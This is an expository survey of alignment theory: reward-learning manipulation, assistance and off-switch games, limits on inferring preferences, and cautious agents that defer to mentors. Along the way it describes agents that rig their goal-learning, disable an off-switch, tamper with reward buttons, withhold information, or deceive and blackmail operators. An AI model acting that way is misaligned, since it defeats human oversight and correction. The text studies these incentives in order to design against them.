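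In the example, a child chooses a parent to ask about careers and adopts the first recommendation as a goal. Being a banker is easy and yields 10, while being a doctor yields 1. The classification depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's beliefs | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Uninfluenceable |
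| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker, worth 10 | Doctor, worth 1 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child learns nothing by asking. Choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a goal, and the child gains 9 more by asking the mother than by asking the father. Now suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under both goals. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would give more reward under either goal, banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the utility functions would make the agent do it.

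In the middle row, which parent the child asks doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, though. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that banker is right after asking the mother, or that doctor is right after asking the father, and no fact about that world determines which career is right.

Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses the goal but not the side. The process is unriggable, because the chance that the agent will want white to win is ½ whether or not it presses the switch. But it presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Requiring only that beliefs about the goal stay unchanged on average doesn't prevent this.

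Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a larger set of environments, which gives the same average utility function after every history and so leads to the same behaviour. This equivalence offers a designer little reassurance, because the counterpart need not make sense as a goal. For the middle row, the counterpart assigns a utility function of 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's when both parents would answer banker, which nobody intended.

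### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is whatever instruction will be in an envelope in an hour, it can change its goal by writing the instruction itself. It can't do this if the goal is instead defined as the instruction that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on. In general, the designer fixes a default policy, and the correct utility function is the one the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy.

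They compared the two kinds of agent in a grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is nearer than the mother. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of ½.

| What the agent knows about the answers | Agent that learns by asking | Counterfactual agent |
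|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 |

Because only a conversation can change the ordinary agent's goal, it makes a pointless trip in the first row to hear an answer it already knows, and it avoids asking in the second. It calculates that staying uncertain and taking the money is worth 4.9.

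The counterfactual agent avoids these mistakes, but its designer must decide in advance whose answer counts and define "asking" and "mother" in terms the agent can apply to its model of the world. This is another instance of the ontology identification problem. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct mistakes in the goal later may therefore have to accept some risk that the agent will influence the correction.

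An uninfluenceable process also presupposes that the right goal is a fact the agent can't change, but an AI system that people use every day may change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses a model by Carroll and colleagues in which a person's reward function is part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can alter it. Learning from demonstrations then favours the preferences people had at the start, while training on human feedback favours the judgements they make after interacting with the system. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious criterion: accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every possible reward function. A policy that changes someone's preferences and then satisfies the new ones fails this test if it is worse than doing nothing according to the old ones. The test also rejects otherwise useful policies that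 are worse than doing nothing according to just one possible reward function.

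## Assistance games and the limits of inferring what people want (from 2016)

A value learner treats people as part of its environment and infers the goal from whatever evidence it observes there. But a person who wants help has a reason to make that evidence clear. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore models goal learning as a game between a person and a machine, in which both gain when the machine understands the person. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

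The model addresses two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning could wrongly adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because the robot never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate.

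### Teaching and asking as optimal play

The players are a human and a robot, and a parameter θ describes what the human wants. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state s and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. The human observes θ, but the robot does not.
2. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions, aᴴ and aᴿ.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which the robot can't observe, and each sees what the other did.
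4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and on both actions.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The payoff depends on θ and on what happens in the world, and the human's behaviour only provides information about θ, so the robot has no reward channel to seize.

Teaching can be the best way to play, even though it isn't written into the rules. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

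Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who thinks only about the first move makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human's move is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Outside this range, the two can do better by making only the better kind, because 92 of those items are worth more than 51.

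Asking the human which item they prefer can be worthwhile for the same reason. With no information, the robot's best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it knew which item the human preferred, it would make 90 of that kind, worth 67.5 on average. The robot should therefore ask if doing so reduces the total value by less than 17.5.

The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, which makes these games far easier to solve than most games with hidden information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. But an optimal solution is a pair of policies that fit each other, as if the human and the robot had agreed on a code beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues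 acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow the human's policy.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses an assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, U. It can carry out the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

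Suppose the action's value U is +10 or −8 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 8 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows U and never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is worth 10, so deferring is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 on average. In general, deferring to such a human is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. It is strictly larger than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

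If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

½ · (1 − p) · 10 − ½ · p · 8 = 5 − 9p.

This is better than acting only while p is below 4/9. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Highest error rate at which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
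| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

The human's choice must also depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would never be better than both of the other options. "The Off-Switch Game" also models a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. This human lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 4, the human wrongly stops the good action 8% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 4.1.

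A designer could deliberately keep the robot uncertain, but a robot that underrates its own knowledge is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could find out U by itself with a utility loss of 0.2, disabling the switch and investigating would be worth 4.8, which is better than deferring to a human who errs more than about 2% of the time. The robot defers only as long as the human knows something that the robot can't learn elsewhere with a smaller loss of utility.

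*The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case but does not rely on uncertainty. The machine learns from the structure of the rewards when to act and when to ask, so its deference is only as reliable as those rewards.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

The robot in these games already knows how the human's behaviour depends on what the human wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn this relationship from behaviour as well. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help with the only remaining task, which is to separate the planner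 from the reward function.

They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. Take a gardener who waters the plants every day but often forgets on Sundays. All the following explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Reward function | Planner | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Sensible but forgetful | Remind the gardener on Sundays |
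| Dead plants | Acts as a sensible but forgetful person with the opposite goal would | Let the plants die |
| 1 for whatever the gardener does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational | The gardener makes no mistakes |
| −1 for whatever the gardener does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly irrational | Everything the gardener does is a mistake |
| 0 for everything | Acts the same way whatever the reward function | Nothing matters |

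A preference for simple explanations doesn't favour the first row. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the gardener's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three rows add only a few bits to that description, whereas the first row also has to specify which habits are mistakes and how serious each one is. If this took 100 extra bits, the universal prior would give each of the last three rows roughly 2^100 times the weight of the first. The second row reverses both parts of the first, which takes only a few bits, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite either.

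Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the last three rows and the reversal for any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. For example, an explanation has to include the detail that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

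People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and propose building such "normative assumptions" into machines. One such assumption might be that people usually mean what they say. Without some assumption like this, asking the gardener doesn't help, because the answer is more behaviour to explain.

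Looking inside the person's head might help, but it also requires assumptions. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. The decision is the same, but she bases her estimate on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. To tell the two cases apart, an observer must know what the variables in Alice's head refer to, which is the ontology identification problem again.

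The result therefore applies to a machine that starts with only a preference for simplicity, as a universal agent does. The designers of an assistance game avoid it by specifying how the human acts, but the robot will misread the human if they specify this wrongly.

### Humans who err or know too little

Several later papers study less idealised humans. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this analysis models an irrational human as someone who minimises utility. In their version, the human has trouble distinguishing options of similar value, and the robot learns the human's utility function from a list of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes is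 better. They prove that the robot will stay under the supervision of such a human only if it represents its uncertainty about the utility function. A network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't meet this condition.

The group's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the way developers collect preferences can make people look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two answers they can't compare may pick one at random and the other the next time. The robot will interpret the reversal as an error, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to reply that neither option is better.

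A helpful assistant may also have a reason to hide information, according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). This can happen when the human chooses noisily, as in the formula with β. Suppose β is 1 and a gardener believes that one fertiliser is better than another by 3 units. The gardener picks the worse one 4.7% of the time, for an average loss of 0.14. The assistant could reveal a detail that is equally likely to change the difference to 5 or to 1. With a difference of 1, the gardener picks the worse one 27% of the time, and the average loss over both cases rises to 0.15. An assistant that aims only for the best average result will therefore withhold the detail. The paper also finds that an assistant may interfere with observations to learn what the human prefers, but not if the human plays optimally or can communicate preferences directly.

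Another difficulty is that a robot may be impossible to correct even when the human acts sensibly. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the person wants either shape A or shape B. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A literal-minded robot assumes that a person who wants B chooses between the two places at random. If it initially gives A probability b, then after seeing a block at the side it gives A probability

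2b/(1 + b).

With b at 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still builds B. A block on top would make the robot certain of B. The person therefore cannot get shape A whenever b is below 1/3.

A robot reasons differently if it expects people to communicate through their actions. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves the game, provided a distinct action can signal each goal. Other researchers have worried that this kind of robot will misunderstand people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it responds more to what people do, so people can steer it more easily.

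### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, most with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In this game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

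A standard reinforcement learning method failed. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One neural network predicts the plan and the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the game will go. A tree search, like those in chess and Go programs, combines these predictions to choose a move.

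The method needs a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. After five minutes of building alone, participants had finished 42% of a house on average. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward had finished at least 96%, and one trained only to imitate the recordings had finished 17%. A combination of imitation and planning reached 44%, so the team used that. The table shows how different assistants did with this simulated human on houses they had not seen before:

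| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

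Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, because they found that hard to apply in this setting. The experiment also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers gave each participant a plan to build and so knew every goal while modelling how people behave.

They hope to train language models in the same way, with messages as actions and a hidden description of the user's task as θ. A second language model would judge whether the conversation completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

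### Assistance games for universal agents

Unlike AIXI, the Minecraft assistant starts with information about what a block is, which actions are the human's and what form a goal takes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) extend their argument about reward to assistance games, where they expect an advanced agent to tamper with the evidence about its goal.

Suppose a gardener presses a green button when the greenhouse looks good. The machine may conclude that the gardener wants healthy plants, or wants the button to register presses. The agent in the magic-box example could settle this kind of question by tampering once, but a machine in an assistance game never sees the reward, so it would learn nothing from tampering.

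Whether the machine tampers then depends on how plausible it finds the button hypothesis. Suppose it gives this hypothesis probability q, and that looking after the plants is worth 0.7 under both. Taking over the button is worth 1 if the button is what matters. If the plants are what matters, it is worth 0.7 − c, where c is the harm to the plants from the lost work and the lost feedback. Taking over pays when

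0.3q > (1 − q)c.

If c is 0.1, q has to be above 25%, but if c is 0.01, just over 3% is enough. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning has the same weakness because it assumes that goals of this kind have little prior weight.

In July 2026, Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, an organisation that studies AI safety using AIXI and its variants. A commenter objected that AIXI models the wrong problem. People use rewards as a signal to get the behaviour they want, and AIXI's definition leaves this out. The commenter therefore held that advanced AI has to solve an assistance game, which AIXI does not solve. On this view, an argument that relies on ranking hypotheses about human wishes roughly as AIXI would has little bearing on useful systems. The commenter also found it odd to combine a learner of unlimited ability with the crudest possible human signal. People know that they learn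 about others only through their own eyes and ears, yet they still find out what others want.

Wyeth had raised an objection to assistance games themselves earlier in 2026. These games include the human as a given part of their setup, but AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts, and nothing in them is marked as a person. A designer could count whatever comes through a particular computer terminal as the human's actions, but it would then be unclear what a terminal's utility function is.

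The commenter is right that results about AIXI do not automatically carry over to assistance games, because AIXI can observe the number it maximises and the robot in an assistance game can't. The designers can also rule out the button hypothesis by allowing only goals that concern plants. But this requires a model in which they can identify plants and gardeners, and Wyeth objects that a universal agent doesn't come with one. The assistance game may well be the right problem, but nobody has yet stated it for such an agent.

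The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that people understand each other through shared assumptions that a preference for simplicity doesn't supply. A richer signal could help a machine that already has such assumptions. For example, if the gardener writes "I don't care about the button", this counts against the button hypothesis only if the machine already treats the gardener's words as evidence of what the gardener wants.

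Wyeth is sceptical of aiming directly at human values. He has more confidence in a system that keeps asking for clarification of its goals and does little damage in the meantime.

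## Cautious agents that defer to human mentors (from 2019)

An imperfect goal is most dangerous when an agent pursues it in a way its designers did not foresee. From 2019, some researchers therefore kept AIXI's reward unchanged and tried to limit what an agent would do to increase it. In their designs, the agent sometimes lets a mentor (a trusted human or policy) choose its actions for a while.

An agent without a mentor can't be both safe and certain to learn. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, the agent can find out which action leads to heaven and which to hell only by trying one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in 2021 that an agent guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. A mentor who already knows a safe action can demonstrate it.

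### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI acts in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward of the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

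This arrangement is meant to remove the incentive to seize power. BoMAI could persuade the operator to do something outside, but the episode's rewards are settled by the time the operator leaves. If the door opens with ten steps left, each of which would have earned 0.7, BoMAI loses 7 in reward and gains nothing. A short horizon also kept the earlier agent from seizing its reward channel, but BoMAI's episodes can be longer because any power it gained outside would come too late to affect the rewards it maximises.

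The mentor is a second person who takes over for whole episodes. Before each episode, BoMAI estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act, and hands over with a probability proportional to that amount. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the chance of handing over exceeds 1% in only a finite number of episodes on average. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They expect it to do much better, because people rarely learn everything their observations could teach them.

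However, BoMAI could still have false beliefs about its reward. It might hypothesise that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the cell. As with the magic box and its camera, this hypothesis and the correct one fit the record equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

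Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior so that it favours hypotheses in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program with two work tapes. Between episodes, the program can use an unlimited tape to compute what has happened outside. During an episode, when it outputs rewards, it can use only a short tape of ℓ cells. Its prior weight includes a factor b^ℓ, with b less than 1. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards must simulate those events on the short tape, which takes extra cells and so lowers its prior weight.

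If the program for the memory-cell hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the one for the true hypothesis but needs 10 more cells, it starts with 2^30 · b^10 times the true hypothesis's weight. With b at ½, that is about a million times. The true hypothesis starts with more weight only if b is below ⅛.

A hypothesis is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The safety theorem states that, as b approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans with only benign hypotheses approaches 1. The theorem assumes that any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory on its short tape than the truth does.

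The assumption is plausible, because modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But it compares an approximate hypothesis with a perfect one. A perfect model of the operator might need so much memory that a rougher model could include some of the outside world without using more. Cohen and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the assumption only to hypotheses whose total future error is tiny, but they do not prove the assumption. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a public leaderboard for learning agents, where the better-scoring agents used more memory in larger environments.

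The theorem also holds only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that it will aim for convincing answers, which may not be correct, and that it might try to blackmail the operator. They consider deception tolerable in an unambitious agent, because operators who discover a faulty answer can come back better prepared and ask for the best arguments against the next one. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat a blackmail threat by doing nothing after leaving.

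### Planning for the worst likely case

An agent confined to a sealed room can't do tasks in the outside world, such as watering plants. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that acts in the outside world and plans over the long term, but avoids doing anything new unless it is very confident about the result.

At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them:

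arg max{π} min{ν} V(π, ν), where ν ranges over the hypotheses it has kept.

Suppose the greenhouse agent is considering a new pesticide, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of the usual watering | Value of the pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pesticide works well | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| It works fairly well | 7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| It ruins the soil for good | 3% | 0.7 | 0 |

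AIXI would use the pesticide, which has an average value of 0.87. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two hypotheses and also uses the pesticide, because its worst-case value under those two is 0.8. With β at 0.98, the agent keeps all three hypotheses and continues watering.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent's worst-case value is 0.7 and the mentor would get 0.9, the agent defers with probability 10%. It always defers when its own worst-case value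 is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove two guarantees. First, the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to 0. Second, for any event E that a computer can recognise quickly enough from the history, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

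The proof of the second guarantee uses an imaginary environment μ_E, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. μ_E resembles Hell in Leike and Hutter's two-button example, which kept the agent from ever trying the better button, but here it acts as a safeguard. Until E happens, μ_E predicts as well as the true environment, so evidence can't reduce its weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor causes E and rewards continue, μ_E is refuted, and the agent may later cause E too.

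The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the imaginary environment. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and E takes another 20, this weight is about 2^(−1020), and β has to be absurdly close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action. If this raised the weight of the true environment to ½, and so w(μ_E) to 2^(−21), a 99% guarantee would require 1 − β to be about 5 in a billion.

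The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives a reward of ½. The agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time, however high β is. It respects precedent about which events happen but need not copy how often the mentor takes each action.

### Mistakes that the guarantee forgives

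The first guarantee compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the agent's current situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that standards of this kind don't count earlier disasters against the agent. Once the agent is in hell, every policy earns 0, so the agent matches its mentor perfectly. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and they give an algorithm for which both the average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help go to 0.

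They get this stronger result by assuming that the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, less reliably the more the states differ. Their bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which states vary. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall per step is still 39% of its initial value after a billion steps. Vanessa Kosoy had proved a related result in 2019 for a finite number of states and hypotheses. There, the agent can eventually do better than a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

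Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid disaster in every round. A 99.9% chance of safety per round gives a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. They show that in general any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies instead on a prior that contains the truth along with every μ_E that matters.

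### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution with a simpler change to AIXI. The title refers to payments generous enough to keep an employee from leaving. The agent believes that rewards can range from −L to 1, where L is a large number, but the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of real rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

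Suppose familiar work gives a reward of 0.7 per step, while a new plan gives −L per step forever with probability p and 1 per step forever otherwise. Ebtekar and Cohen scale values so that a constant reward r has value r. The plan is worth 1 − (L + 1)p, so the agent rejects it when p is above 0.3/(L + 1). If every available plan carries such a risk and p is at least 2/(L + 1), even the best plan is worth −1 or less, and the program takes the decision away from the planner.

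| L | The agent rejects the new plan if p is above | A mentor takes over if every plan has p of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – |
| 99 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 999 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 999,999 | 0.00003% | 0.0002% |

The complete agent works as follows at each step t:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), the program picks one of the mentors at random. That mentor acts for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount.
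3. If no such turn begins and the best value the agent can expect is −1 or less, a mentor chooses this one action.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, as AIXI would.

The random turns let the agent find out what the mentors know, and the value check is the safety mechanism. A new agent gives a lot of weight to worlds that pay −L, so mentors may do much of the early work. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety check calls a mentor is at most

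L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The total is finite but can be very large. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is about 69 million steps.

This setting also requires a rule for the rewards that are missing when a hypothesis stops making predictions. Ebtekar and Cohen count a missing reward as 0, but note that counting it as −L would also work, which would be a case of the Choquet integral that Wyeth and Hutter use.

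### How quickly the agent catches up with its mentors

The main performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, starting from each situation the agent reaches. The sum of the squared differences in value over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · ln T. It follows that for any ε above 0, the agent falls short of the best mentor by ε or more on fewer than about T^(2/3+ε) of the first T steps. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε). When ε is small, T^(2/3+ε) grows more slowly than T, so the share of these steps goes to 0. The 2020 agent's guarantee gave no such rate and covered only one mentor.

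The comparison forgives earlier mistakes, as it did in 2020, and the approach to the limit may be slow. With γ at 0.99, the schedule for random turns gives these figures, leaving out the steps on which the safety check calls a mentor:

| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of a turn | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
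| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

The constants in the theorem are also large. The biggest term is 4(L + 2)² · ln(1/w(μ)) · T^(2/3) for an agent with one mentor. With L at 999 and a 1,000-bit environment, this term is smaller than T only after about 2 × 10^28 steps. Before then the bound is trivial, because the squared difference at each step can't exceed 1. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

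### Stopping complexity and the safety proof

The safety theorem requires a measure of how new a situation is. Ebtekar and Cohen use the stopping complexity of a history, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end without reading further. Other researchers introduced this idea in 2017 and 2018.

For example, a history could record a 1 for each day the agent uses pesticide and a 0 for every other day. A history of many 0s followed by a single 1 has a low stopping complexity, because the short program "stop at the first 1" halts exactly at its end. A history of 837,412 0s has a higher stopping complexity, because a program that halts at its end has to specify the number of days, which takes about 20 bits plus some overhead. Most ordinary moments have a higher stopping complexity than the first occurrence of something simple.

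The measure also picks out some moments that aren't unusual in any practical sense. Day 1,048,576 has a low stopping complexity because the number is 2^20, which a short program can calculate. With a large enough L, the agent would call a mentor on that day even if nothing had changed in the greenhouse.

The related stopping probability M(h) is the chance that a program made of coin flips halts exactly at the end of the history h. These probabilities add up to less than 1 along any history, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more. The proof then takes five steps:

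1. Combine any program that simulates a world with any program that reads the history and may halt. In the combined world, everything proceeds normally until the second program halts, and every reward after that is −L. The instructions for combining them have a fixed length of c bits.
2. Until the second program halts, the combined world makes the same predictions as the original one, so the agent's experience can't count against it.
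3. After history h, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−c) · M(h) to receiving −L forever.
4. The best value it can expect is then at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−c) · M(h). This is −1 or less if M(h) is at least 2^(c+1)/(L + 1), and a mentor takes over.
5. The same calculation applies to the history with a possible next action added to it. An action that would bring the stopping probability up to this level is worth −1 or less. The planner acts only when it has an option worth more than −1, so it never picks such an action.

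The last step covers harmful events. Let E be any event that a program can detect from the history, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. The instruction "stop the first time E happens" is only slightly longer than K(E), so the stopping probability at that moment is at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent never causes E until one of its mentors has. C is a constant that collects all the fixed overheads. It depends on the universal machine but not on E, L or the history.

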